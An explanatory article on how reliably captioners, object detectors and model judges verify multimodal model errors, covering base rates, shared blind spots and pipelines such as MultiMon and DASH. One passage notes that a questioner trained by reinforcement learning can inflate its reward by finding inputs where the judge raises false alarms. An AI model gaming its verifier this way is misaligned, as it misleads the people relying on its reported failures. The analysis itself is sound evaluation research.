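# How reliably captioners and model judges verify the errors of multimodal models

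## What does it mean to verify a multimodal error with another model?

A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data, most often images and text. To find out where such a model fails, researchers run it on a very large number of inputs, collect the outputs that look suspicious, and then decide which are wrong. There are usually far too many for people to check, so a second model checks them. The second model also makes mistakes, and the kind of mistakes it makes determines how useful the search is.

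A user shows a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text) a photograph of a dog standing side-on and asks, "Is the dog facing left or right?" The model answers "left". *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the models of late 2023 on this question and 299 others that were meant to be just as easy. To verify the error, a second model has to decide whether "left" is wrong.

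The target is the model that gave the answer. A verifier is any automatic component that checks the answer, such as an object detector or a program that scores how well a sentence fits an image. A judge is a language model or vision-language model that acts as a verifier by following written instructions. Some judges accept only text, so they need a captioner, a model that describes the image in words. If that description is just "a brown dog on a lawn", the judge can do little better than guess about details the description omits.

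Asking the target model to check itself would avoid the need for a second model, but a model can be consistently wrong. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed eye-test charts of the letter E, turned in one of four directions, to the consumer chat versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. Accuracy across all the charts ranged from 43.0% for Gemini in its fast mode to 97.0%. On charts where every E pointed the same way, Gemini in that mode gave one direction for the whole chart in 96% of trials, so a consistency check would have passed the least accurate of the four models.

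Recent models still make mistakes like the one about the dog. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on how objects are turned. The best scores were 54.2% on coarse questions (does the car face toward the camera or away?) and 45.0% on fine ones (at what angle?). The newest flagship models were not tested, so the best scores have probably risen since.

The output to be verified is either text or a picture, depending on the target model. An image-to-text target produces words about a picture, such as an answer or a caption, and those words may be wrong about the picture. A text-to-image target produces a picture from a prompt, and the picture may not match the prompt. For example, it may show a dog facing right when the prompt asks for one facing left. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) test judges on both kinds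 of target with planted errors, which are mistakes inserted into a correct output to see whether the judge notices them. In a text they might change a red car to a blue one, and in a picture they might misspell COFFEE on a shop sign. A prompt leaves more unspecified than a photograph does. If it asks only for "a dog", the dog can face either way, and a judge that objects to one direction has raised a false alarm.

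Khan and colleagues also separate three ways of putting the question to a judge. In single-answer scoring, the judge grades one output. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs. In reference-guided scoring, it grades an output using a reference, which is an answer known or presumed to be correct. A search for unknown failures usually has to use single-answer scoring because nobody has the correct answers. References can also be imperfect. Khan and colleagues generated theirs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then reviewed them by hand, noting that their test did not need perfect ones.

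### The parts of a vision-language model

The target and the judge are often the same kind of model, and later arguments depend on which parts they share. Most vision-language models have three parts. The vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). The connector, often a single matrix or a small neural network, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and predicts the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the notation of *Vision Inference Former* (2026), slightly simplified, the encoder E turns an image I into V = E(I), the connector f turns V into Z = f(V), and the language model continues from Z and the text. All the information the language model gets about this particular dog has to come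 through V.

Liu, Li and colleagues built the early model LLaVA this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), using a ready-made CLIP encoder, a trainable matrix and a language model called Vicuna. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps the layout but uses a different encoder and a different language model, Qwen3. Because the parts are interchangeable, a target and a judge from different companies may still contain the same encoder. Some models have no separate encoder, but *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) still describes attaching a pre-trained one as the dominant design.

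In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and scores all N × N combinations of an image with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones, which number about a billion per step at their batch size of 32,768. SigLIP, a common successor, also learns by matching images with texts, but it scores each pair separately instead of against the whole batch. Such training rewards an encoder for keeping information that distinguishes one caption from another. The caption "A dog on a lawn" fits a photograph whichever way the dog faces, so training does little to make the encoder record direction unless captions mention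 it.

DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) learned from 142 million images without text, because captions "only approximate the rich information in images". Training uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and gives them different crops of the same image. It pushes the student's output toward the teacher's, while the teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's. Training also hides some patches from the student, which then has to match the teacher's output for them. Because DINOv2 learned without text, its vectors have no link to words. Unlike CLIP, it would need further training to score a photograph against a sentence such as "a dog facing left".

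Tong and colleagues used this difference to search for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They inspected the pairs by eye and wrote questions about the differences they saw, including the dog question.

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) show in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* that a direction error can arise after the encoder, in which case two models with the same encoder need not both make it. They rotated pictures in steps of one degree and trained a linear regression to predict the angle from the encoder's output. The average error stayed below 3 degrees for CLIP, SigLIP and the encoder inside Qwen2.5-VL. Yet when they asked LLaVA-OneVision, which uses SigLIP, for the angle, it answered 90 degrees for 149 of 180 versions of a dog picture. The angle was in V, but the language model failed to use it. They trained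 the regression on other rotations of the same few pictures, so the result does not settle whether an encoder records which way a new dog faces.

### Counting verdicts against the truth

"Positive" will always mean that the target is wrong. The usage follows medicine, where a positive test is bad news. Comparing the judge's verdict with the truth gives four cases:

| | Target is wrong | Target is correct |
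|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the output | caught error (true positive) | false alarm (false positive) |
| Judge passes the output | miss (false negative) | correct pass (true negative) |

In practice, the truth in this table is a human label, and people also make mistakes. The four volunteers who took Tong and colleagues' test averaged 95.7%. Some questions also have no definite answer without a convention, such as whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's.

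Four rates follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags.
- The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs that the judge passes.
- Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly wrong.

A judge's precision, the share of the outputs it flags that are actually wrong, depends partly on how often the target model errs. If a share p of the target's outputs is wrong, and the judge has sensitivity s and specificity c, then precision = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)). When p is much smaller than the false-alarm rate, 1 − c, most of the outputs the judge flags are correct.

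Many papers instead report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on a share A of the items, and would agree on a share C by chance given how often each of them uses each verdict, then kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C). Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters. Wasif and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37 among their four models in fast mode, which measures how much the models agreed with each other, not whether they were correct.

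### When failures are rare

Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the judge flags 80 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 correct outputs, which adds 1,998 false alarms. Only 80 of its 2,078 flags are therefore real errors, a precision of just under 4%.

The same judge looks far better on a test set where half the outputs are wrong:

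| | 1 in 1,000 wrong | 1 in 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3.8% | 97.6% |
| Agreement with the truth | 98.0% | 89.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.07 | 0.78 |

The judge is the same across the columns. Raw agreement is higher when errors are rare, and a judge that passed every output would then reach 99.9% agreement with a kappa of zero. Precision and kappa measured on a balanced benchmark therefore do not carry over to a search for rare failures. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, provided that the benchmark's errors resemble those in the search.

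A precision of 4% is inconvenient but manageable, because people can check the flagged outputs. At half a minute each, the 2,078 flagged outputs take about 17 hours to check, compared with more than 800 hours for all 100,000. This check separates the 80 real errors from the false alarms.

Nothing marks the 20 misses among the 97,922 passed outputs. Someone who reads 500 of the passed outputs at random has roughly a 90% chance of finding no miss, and could easily be reassured. A calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, has the same problem, because 1,000 outputs drawn at random will contain about one error, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. With a better sample, statistics can correct the overall failure rate, but they can't identify the missed outputs. Experimenters can get around the shortage by planting as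 many errors as they need, but planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the mistakes a target makes unprompted.

The first question about a verifier is how often it errs, and especially how often it misses an error. The second is whether it errs on the same kinds of input as the target model, which an average can't show. If 20 of a target's 100 wrong outputs have a dog facing the wrong way and the other 80 have assorted errors, a judge that catches all the assorted errors and none of the dogs has a sensitivity of 80%, the same as a judge that misses 20 errors at random. But people reading its flags won't learn that the target has a systematic failure, meaning a describable kind of input on which it errs far more often than usual. The dogs are a shared blind spot of the target and the judge. Researchers usually measure the general tendency of two models to err on the same items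 with the phi coefficient, a correlation between their errors that is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both models are wrong on exactly the same items.

The E charts contain something close to a real case. In fast mode, Claude and Gemini both scored 0.0% on the chart where every E pointed up. With four possible answers, they could both be wrong and still disagree. Claude mostly read the upward E as "down", while Gemini's most common wrong answer across all the charts was "right". A judge built on Claude might have flagged Gemini's "right" as an error and been correct by luck. The dog question has only two possible answers, so a judge that also misreads the dog gives the same wrong answer as the target and passes the error.

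## How do failure-discovery pipelines decide that an output is wrong?

A failure-discovery pipeline is a program that searches for inputs on which a target model makes errors and groups those errors into patterns that people can read. It has to decide which outputs are wrong without asking a person. Early pipelines used a simpler proxy for the truth, such as the prompt behind a generated image or a second encoder. Some newer ones instead use a vision-language model as the judge, which can check many more kinds of answer.

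### Generating images from a known label

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated images from known labels to test an image classifier, a model that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list. They gave Imagen, a text-to-image model, a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and passed the picture to the classifier. Since they had asked for a fly, they counted "fly" as the correct answer without anyone having to look at the picture.

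Wiles and colleagues used a lenient rule for errors because some labels are closely related. In their main experiments, they counted an error only if none of the classifier's top three guesses was the right label or shared its parent category in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories.

A captioner called Flamingo then described the misclassified pictures in short sentences. The pipeline generated new pictures from each description and measured how often the classifier failed on them. For a classifier f, a picture x with label y and a description z, the aim was to find a z for which

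P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y),

meaning that the classifier fails more often on pictures that fit the description than on pictures of that label in general. For plain pictures of flies the failure rate was 0.48%. Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised it to 4.11%, and the share of flies that the classifier took for bees rose from 0.0014% to 0.72%.

The captioner here only proposes patterns and does not help decide whether an output is wrong. It could not have caught a badly drawn picture anyway, because Wiles and colleagues forced every caption to begin with the original prompt, including the label. When one prompt asked for a saltshaker with a lemon slice on its side, Imagen drew the lemon without a visible saltshaker. The caption would still have opened with "a realistic photograph of a saltshaker", and the pipeline would have recorded a classifier's correct answer of "lemon"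 as an error.

Wiles and colleagues checked ten pictures for each of 200 labels to measure how often the generator draws the wrong thing. Of these 2,000 pictures, 3.95% did not show the label, and 1.45% showed something from the wrong WordNet family, which is the kind of mistake that matters under their rule. That 1.45% is higher than the classifier's failure rates with plain prompts, which were 0.11% for Persian cats, 0.48% for flies and 0.93% for crayfish. If the generator drew 1.45% of Persian cats as something else, and the classifier recognised what was really there, the failure rate for cats could not be as low as 0.11%. The generator's error rate must therefore vary a lot between labels, and they did find one label, porcupine, that it repeatedly drew wrongly. So an average over 200 labels can't show how many of the reported failures for any one label are real.

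Real photographs give better support for the patterns. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs of flies and 30 of flies on flowers from Google Image Search. The classifier labelled none of the first set as bees and two of the second. They also tested a longer list of 36 confusions, such as mistaking a flying robin for a hummingbird, using up to 100 search results per prompt and five classifiers. Six of the confusions appeared in the photographs, and they were more common when the search included the added description. The other 30 never appeared. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to having too few photographs. That is plausible for errors this rare, but it leaves most of the list unconfirmed.

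The method also misses many failures because generated pictures tend to be typical. On ordinary test photographs of Persian cats, flies and crayfish, the same classifier failed 16%, 8% and 18% of the time, many times more often than on the generated pictures. Even among generated pictures, the search can miss a worse pattern than the one it reports. For Persian cats, it reported green backgrounds, which had a failure rate of 0.64%. Cats walking in snow had a failure rate of 8.15%, but the generator seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt specifies snow.

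A prompt can serve as ground truth only for details that the image generator draws reliably. If the prompt asks for a dog facing left but the generator draws it facing right, the pipeline will mark a target model wrong for correctly answering "right".

### Comparing two encoders

The next system, MultiMon, tests whether image generators follow prompts like that. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, based it on what they called erroneous agreement. If two inputs mean different things but produce the same output, that output must be wrong for at least one of them. For example, if a generator draws the same picture for "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", it got at least one prompt wrong, and we can tell this without knowing what the right picture looks like.

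MultiMon doesn't even need to generate the pictures. Many image generators of the time used CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors, so two sentences with nearly the same CLIP vector were likely to give nearly the same picture. To decide whether the sentences differed in meaning, Tong and his co-authors compared them with a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa. The pipeline has three steps:

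1. Scraping: it compares every pair of sentences in a large collection, such as the captions of the COCO image dataset. It keeps pairs whose cosine similarity in DistilRoBERTa is below 0.7, and takes the 150 of these with the highest similarity in CLIP.
2. Categorising: it shows the 150 pairs to a language model and asks what kinds of difference the encoder is missing. GPT-4 named 14, including negation, quantity, spatial relations and who does what to whom.
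3. Generating: it asks GPT-4 for new pairs of each kind, 82 per kind, and counts a pair as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

During scraping, DistilRoBERTa provides the evidence that two sentences differ in meaning. The generation step has no DistilRoBERTa threshold, so the evidence there depends on GPT-4 having written two sentences that call for different pictures. With GPT-4 in both roles, success rates ranged from 100% for negation to 1.2% for homonyms, where CLIP usually distinguished the two sentences.

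High CLIP similarity is only indirect evidence of a wrong picture, so Tong and his co-authors checked the pictures by hand. They took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from an otherwise identical baseline that started from random pairs of captions. For each pair, they picked one of four image generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion, or Midjourney 5.1) and made a picture from each sentence. Two of the researchers labelled all 400 pictures without knowing which system had produced the pair. They saw one picture at a time with both sentences and marked whether it matched the first, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if at least one picture was matched to the wrong sentence or to neither.

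By that measure, 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs produced errors, against 20.5% of the baseline's. The labellers also judged that about 9% of MultiMon's pairs described the same pictures, so the generator had no real difference to miss. The threshold of 0.88 came from the same labels, which showed the share of pairs with a wrong picture jumping to about 65% at that point. A "success" near the threshold is therefore only probably an error.

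MultiMon's search misses some failures. Tong and his co-authors set the DistilRoBERTa threshold low to keep out near-duplicates, and they acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score above it. If DistilRoBERTa also scores "a sky with clouds" and "a sky without clouds" as nearly the same, MultiMon discards the pair, however badly the generators handle it. MultiMon also can't detect errors that arise after the text encoder. Such errors probably account for part of the baseline's 20.5%, since those pairs weren't selected for high CLIP similarity.

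The results also cast doubt on how independent two encoders are. Tong and his co-authors tried 27 prompts they had used as illustrations on two generators with other text encoders, DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3. About 70% still produced errors. These examples were hand-picked, so the rate for MultiMon's prompts in general may well be lower, but using a different encoder clearly did not guarantee different mistakes. The researchers suggest that the encoders' training data may share gaps. The image pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which Tong also led, apply MultiMon's idea to pictures, with DINOv2 in place of DistilRoBERTa.

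### Using an object detector

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for real photographs in which vision-language models reported seeing an object that was absent. They asked the models "Can you see a leopard in this image?", and the same question about 379 other objects. The images came from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, which is far too large for people to label.

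An object detector called OWLv2 served as the ground truth. Given an object's name and an image, it draws boxes around the places where the object might be and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. Augustin and colleagues rejected an image if its highest confidence was above 0.1. They chose this low threshold because the more serious mistake was to miss an object that was really there, which would cause a correct "yes" to be counted as a hallucination.

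They had two ways of starting the search. In DASH-LLM, a language model (Llama 3.1-70B) writes 50 descriptions of scenes that go with an object but don't contain it. For a fire truck, it might describe firefighters at a training drill. DASH-OPT starts from the same 50 descriptions, turns each into a generated image, and then adjusts the inputs C of the image generator over 25 steps to make this sum as small as possible:

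−log p_target("Yes" | image) − log(1 − p_detector(object | image)).

The first term shrinks as the target's confidence that the object is there rises, and the second shrinks as the detector's confidence falls.

The two methods then work the same way. For each of the 50 descriptions or generated images, the pipeline uses CLIP similarity to fetch the 20 closest images from ReLAION-5B. It keeps an image if it passes the detector's threshold and the target answers "yes" to it. For each image it keeps, it fetches 50 more similar ones and applies the same two tests, to check whether the error is systematic or a one-off. Finally, it clusters the remaining images.

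Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and collected about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. DASH-OPT found more images than DASH-LLM for every model (221,700 against 99,300 for PaliGemma). It also found errors that people would be unlikely to look for. For example, DASH-OPT found images of beads that PaliGemma mistook for a leopard, while DASH-LLM found mountainsides that the model mistook for a ptarmigan, a bird that lives in the mountains.

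DASH checked its detector by labelling ten random images for each of the 380 objects, all from the DASH-OPT results for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of the images, so PaliGemma's "yes" was correct for those. Another 7.8% were ambiguous, such as a close-up of a flat surface that could be a coffee table. The remaining 87% were clear errors by PaliGemma, a good result for a pipeline without human labels. However, the 5.2% measures false alarms only among the images that the search kept. It doesn't measure how often the detector overlooks an object in general, or how many real hallucinations the pipeline discarded.

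A few objects also accounted for most of the detector's mistakes, and the labellers found none for most objects. The detector did not count vans and trucks as cars (partly a matter of convention), missed plush mice and coloured eggs, and gave low confidence to some pots and faucets in plain view.

The low threshold makes the pipeline discard some real failures. For example, if the target wrongly reports a leopard in a picture of beads and the detector's confidence is 0.15, the pipeline discards the image. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold reduces the number of failures they find, and suggest that it could become a limitation with the most advanced targets. They also looked for the opposite error, where the object is present and the target answers "no". The detector did worse on this task, and they recommend replacing it before anyone tries this on a larger scale.

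### Using a vision-language model as the judge

A detector can confirm that a picture contains a dog, but not which way the dog faces. Nor can it check most of what people ask a vision-language model, such as whether the cup is full or what the sign means. A pipeline that looks for unknown failures therefore needs a verifier that accepts any question. The obvious candidate is another vision-language model, which can read the image together with the question and the target's answer. A text-only judge would have to rely on the caption. For instance, Flamingo described one of the misclassified crayfish by its colour, its antennae and the direction it was facing, which was not enough to explain why the classifier had answered "chainlink fence".

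*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to teach one model to ask questions that the target gets wrong. A vision-language model serves as the verifier. The trained questioner found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and covered 11 skills that none of the alternatives had tested. No person has to write questions or mark answers during training, so the search can continue for as long as there is computing power. The comparison depends on how many of the failures in each count are real.

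*FuzzingRL* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to concentrate on a target's weaknesses. It builds on fuzz testing in software, where a program turns a few seed inputs into many systematically varied test cases.

*VLTest* (2026) does report a human check. Its pipeline changes both the image and the text, and reports a failure only if an automated oracle confirms the expected answer. (In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines the correct result of a test.) In one version of the pipeline, the oracle confirmed 81.7% of the candidates. Human labelers who checked a sample agreed with 80.0% to 94.6% of the reported failures, depending on the search method. These agreement rates measure precision, so they don't show how many of the unconfirmed candidates were real failures.

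The DASH results give a rough idea of how often a vision-language model fails to reject the target's mistakes. Augustin and colleagues showed their images to models they had not used in the search and asked the same question. On average, Llama 3.2-VL wrongly answered "yes" for 11% of the images, and the largest Qwen2-VL model for 18%. Prismatic did so for 60% with a CLIP encoder and 43% with a SigLIP encoder.

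If one of these models had judged the target by answering the question itself, it would have passed roughly that share of the target's errors. The estimate is slightly too high because the object was present in a few of the images. Some models are more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. The SigLIP version of Prismatic, for instance, also recognised fewer of the objects that were present (77%, against 83% for the CLIP version). All of these models are at least a year old, and a judge that sees the target's answer and is told to look for mistakes may behave differently.

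### What a search for disagreement collects and discards

Each of these pipelines keeps the cases where two sources disagree, whether the second source is a prompt, an encoder, a detector or a judge. When the target and the verifier disagree about a yes-or-no question, either may be the one that is wrong, so the search collects the verifier's mistakes along with the target's. It also discards every case where both make the same mistake. This selection effect distorts what the collected cases show.

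A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that a pipeline fetches 100,000 images and asks whether each contains a car. Of these, 1,000 show a van that people would count as a car, and the other 99,000 contain no car. The target correctly answers "yes" for all 1,000 vans, but the detector misses 900 of them. The target wrongly answers "yes" for 990 of the images without a car, and the detector makes the same mistake on 99 of those. The detector is right on all the other images.

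| Images | Target finds a car | Detector finds a car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 891 without a car | yes (wrong) | no (right) | real failures, kept |
| 900 with a van | yes (right) | no (wrong) | false alarms, kept |
| 99 without a car | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) | real failures, discarded |

The detector is wrong on only 1% of the images (999 of 100,000), yet half of the 1,791 images that the search keeps are false alarms. If the pipeline then fetches images similar to each one it kept, as DASH does, the problem gets worse. When a false alarm is a photo of a van, most of the similar images will also show vans, so the pipeline may report a large, consistent cluster of "car hallucinations" in which the target was right every time.

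The same thing happens when the second source is a set of human labels. POPE, a popular benchmark for object hallucination, consists of questions about whether an object is in an image, with answers taken from human labels for the COCO dataset. In 4,500 of these questions, the object is labeled as absent. PaliGemma answered "yes" to 137 of them, and Augustin and colleagues rechecked all 137. The object was present in 35 cases, and another 31 were ambiguous. Those 35 wrong labels affect less than 1% of the 4,500 questions but account for about a quarter of PaliGemma's supposed errors. This share would be larger for a better target model, which would make fewer real errors but still be marked wrong where the labels are wrong.

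A search that optimises for disagreement can exploit the verifier's errors as well as the target's. In the notation of the precision formula, where p is the target's error rate and s and c are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the judge flags a share sp + (1 − c)(1 − p) of the outputs. A questioner rewarded for each flag can therefore increase its reward by finding questions on which the target errs more often or questions on which the judge raises more false alarms. The questions in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* became more complex as training went on. Complex questions are harder for the target and probably for the verifier too, so a verifier error rate measured on ordinary questions may be too low by the end of training. The formula that DASH-OPT minimises has a similar weakness, because its second term is equally small whether the image contains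 no leopard or contains one that the detector can't recognise.

Failures that a search discards normally go unexamined, but Augustin and colleagues collected some that a vision-language judge would have discarded. From the DASH images, they selected those for which both Llama 3.2-VL and the largest Qwen2-VL model also answered "yes" when asked whether an object was present. For 70 of the objects, two people then reviewed the selected images and kept only those where they agreed that the object was absent. On each of the remaining 1,341 images, at least one of the original target models and both of the other models had made the same mistake. A pipeline that used either Llama 3.2-VL or the Qwen2-VL model as its judge, and asked it the same question, would have accepted the target's wrong answer on all of these images.

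In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues used the same two models as judges to select images for training PaliGemma not to hallucinate. They kept only images for which both models answered "no", to make sure that the object was really absent. This is sensible for training data, but it also removes the errors that PaliGemma shares with either judge. Even the 1,341 images include only errors that the detector had caught first. Neither collection includes images in which the target, the detector and both judges all wrongly detected an object.

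## What is lost when a caption stands in for the image?

A pipeline that pairs a captioner with a text-only judge never shows the judge the image. This design, caption-then-judge, has three steps:

1. The captioner receives the image, but not the target's answer, and writes a description.
2. The language model receives the description together with the target's claim, such as "the dog is facing left".
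3. It decides whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open, and the pipeline turns that decision into a pass or a flag.

Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, arrived at this design by trial and error. A small language model answered 12 questions about a ten-minute cartoon, making 40 claims and giving a time in the film for each. The first verifier, a small vision-language model, received each claim with the frame from that time and judged whether the image supported it. It approved all 40 claims, including one about a blue car, though the film has no cars.

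Kumar then hid the claims from the vision-language model and had it only describe the frames. A text-only language model compared each description with the claim, but its verdicts depended on the wording of the instructions. With a strict prompt, it flagged all 40 claims, including one that said "squirrel" where the description said "squirrel character". With a more tolerant prompt, it flagged none. This judge had only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might well have done better.

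The final version used a natural language inference model, a classifier built only to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It flagged 11 of the 14 claims that answered trick questions about things absent from the film, and none of the 19 that answered ordinary questions. Kumar checked the other three trick-question claims by hand and found them true. These numbers need some caution because one table in the paper puts the overall flag rate at 68% and another at 30%. Only the 30% fits the breakdown by question.

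Working in text is attractive mainly because it saves computation. The captioner processes an image once, and the pipeline can then check any number of claims against the caption. In *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the language model Qwen2.5-72B answered 33,027 questions from captions in 25 minutes on a single GPU.

Language models may also be better judges than vision-language models. *VisionThink* (2025) reports that text-only judges were more accurate and hallucinated less, and that a user study found no mistakes in 1,000 of their verdicts. But those judges compared the target's answer with a reference, so they didn't need a caption to include the right detail.

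People can also read and search captions. If a verdict looks odd, they can compare the caption with the image to see whether the captioner or the judge went wrong, and they can search for other images whose captions mention the same thing.

### Omissions and hallucinations

A caption can omit a detail or include a hallucinated one. "A brown dog on a lawn" omits which way the dog is facing. If the caption says that a left-facing dog is facing right, a judge relying on it will flag the correct answer "left" as an error and accept the wrong answer "right".

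Under the checking prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a model lists the differences between a new caption and a reference caption, then checks the image wherever the new caption contradicts the reference or goes beyond it. Facts that the new caption leaves out count as omissions, never as hallucinations. In caption-then-judge, a target's claims also often go beyond the caption, but the judge has no image to check them against.

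The pipeline therefore needs a policy for captions that omit the disputed detail. For example, if 60% of captions mention which way the dog faces and 90% of those are right, then 54% of all captions give the right direction, 6% the wrong one and 40% none. In this example, the judge also compares texts perfectly, and captions are equally good whether the target is right or wrong.

When the target is wrong, a correct caption contradicts it and the judge flags the error. A wrong caption agrees with the target, because there are only two directions. The judge's sensitivity is therefore 54% if it passes every claim that the caption leaves open, and 54% + 40% = 94% if it flags them all. When the target is correct, only the 6% of captions that are wrong contradict it. Specificity is then 94% if the judge passes the open claims and 54% if it flags them.

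The lower rows of the table apply this to 100,000 outputs of which 1 in 1,000 is wrong, with people checking each flag in half a minute:

| | Pass if the caption omits the detail | Flag if the caption omits the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54% | 94% |
| Specificity | 94% | 54% |
| Real errors flagged, out of 100 | 54 | 94 |
| False alarms | 5,994 | 45,954 |
| Time to check the flags | 50 hours | 384 hours |

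Neither policy is better overall. If the caption mentions the detail with probability m and is right with probability a when it does, then under both policies

sensitivity + specificity − 1 = m(2a − 1),

which is 0.48 here. The result would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. The policy only decides how the errors divide between misses and false alarms, and the captioner sets the total. A pipeline can also put the open claims aside and send those images to a person or a vision-language judge, but in this example that means 40,000 images, so much of the saving disappears.

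Kumar flagged open claims, which the caption neither confirmed nor contradicted, as well as contradicted ones. Of the 11 flags on trick questions, 4 were for contradicted claims and 7 were for open ones, so flagging only contradictions would have caught 4 of the 11. Flagging open claims caused no false alarms on the ordinary questions, probably because the target had no access to the film. It had written its answers from earlier captions by the same captioner, so its claims seldom went beyond what that captioner tends to mention.

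### How much captions leave out

Even captions written by people leave many questions unanswered. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) compared questions that blind photographers had asked about their pictures with five human captions of each picture, and found that the captions answered at least a third of the questions. That share would probably have been lower if fewer of the questions had been some form of "what is this?"

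*CaptionQA* is a more demanding test, with about 50 multiple-choice questions for each of 657 images. Yang and colleagues listed the information that people need from photographs, documents, product pages and scenes for robots, and had OpenAI models write questions about each item. They removed questions that a language model could answer without the image. Qwen2.5-72B then answered the remaining questions from captions written by 24 models. Except on yes-or-no questions, it could also choose "Cannot answer from the caption", which measures omission directly.

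When the models were told to "Describe this image in detail", the share of such answers on ordinary photographs was 9.7% with captions from GPT-5, 25.0% with captions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40.1% with captions from LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. GPT-5's share rose to 64.6% when the instruction asked for a very short caption. The 60% in the worked example is therefore pessimistic for a strong captioner that writes at length and optimistic for one that writes a single line.

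Captions lost some kinds of information more than others. Averaged over all the captioners, the reader could not answer 4.3% of the questions about which objects were present, compared with 32.5% of those about attributes such as colour and material and 30.6% of those about spatial relations. Scores were about 88% for the type of scene and 52% for orientation, such as which way a dog faces. A few very poor captioners worsen these averages. For instance, captions from the largest InternVL3 model left 89% of the questions unanswerable, compared with 30% for a smaller version, so something may have gone wrong in the larger model's run.

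GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly when it saw the images, and the reader scored about 9 points lower with GPT-5's captions. For the other models in this comparison, the loss ranged from about 11 to 32 points. The captions don't account for all of that loss, since a different model was answering. The 98% also overstates GPT-5's accuracy, because GPT-5 wrote some of the questions, and a question entered the benchmark without human review only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the expected answer. Newer captioners probably omit less.

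Going from "in detail" to "very long and detailed" captions raised accuracy by less than half a point on average. Giving the captioner a list of things to cover made the captions worse in 23 of 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average, because models tended to fill in the list like a form. In a search for unknown failures, nobody can list in advance the details that will matter. The pipeline could instead tell the captioner the question and hide only the target's answer, but it would then need a new caption for each question and lose much of the saving.

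Some judging tasks require very little detail about the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the judge reads captions of at most twelve words that name the type of image and its main subject. The captioner is instructed to leave out findings, diagnoses and any text in the picture. One author reviewed 300 of these captions. Because some images had identical copies, the review covered 1,063 captions, of which 16 needed a correction. Captions this simple are rarely wrong, but a judge could not use them to check a diagnosis.

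A judge may also miss an omission in the caption and give a confident verdict based on a guess. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B no caption, it still picked an answer about 7% of the time.

### How often captions are wrong

Attempts to count hallucinations in captions go back to CHAIR, a 2018 measure that checked only which objects a caption named. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared about 93,000 sentences from ten captioners with the images and marked a sentence wrong if any part of it was wrong. The last column below multiplies each error rate by the average number of sentences in a caption.

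| Captioner | Sentences with an error | Wrong sentences per caption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 1.3 |
| ShareGPT's captioner | 26.6% | 2.3 |

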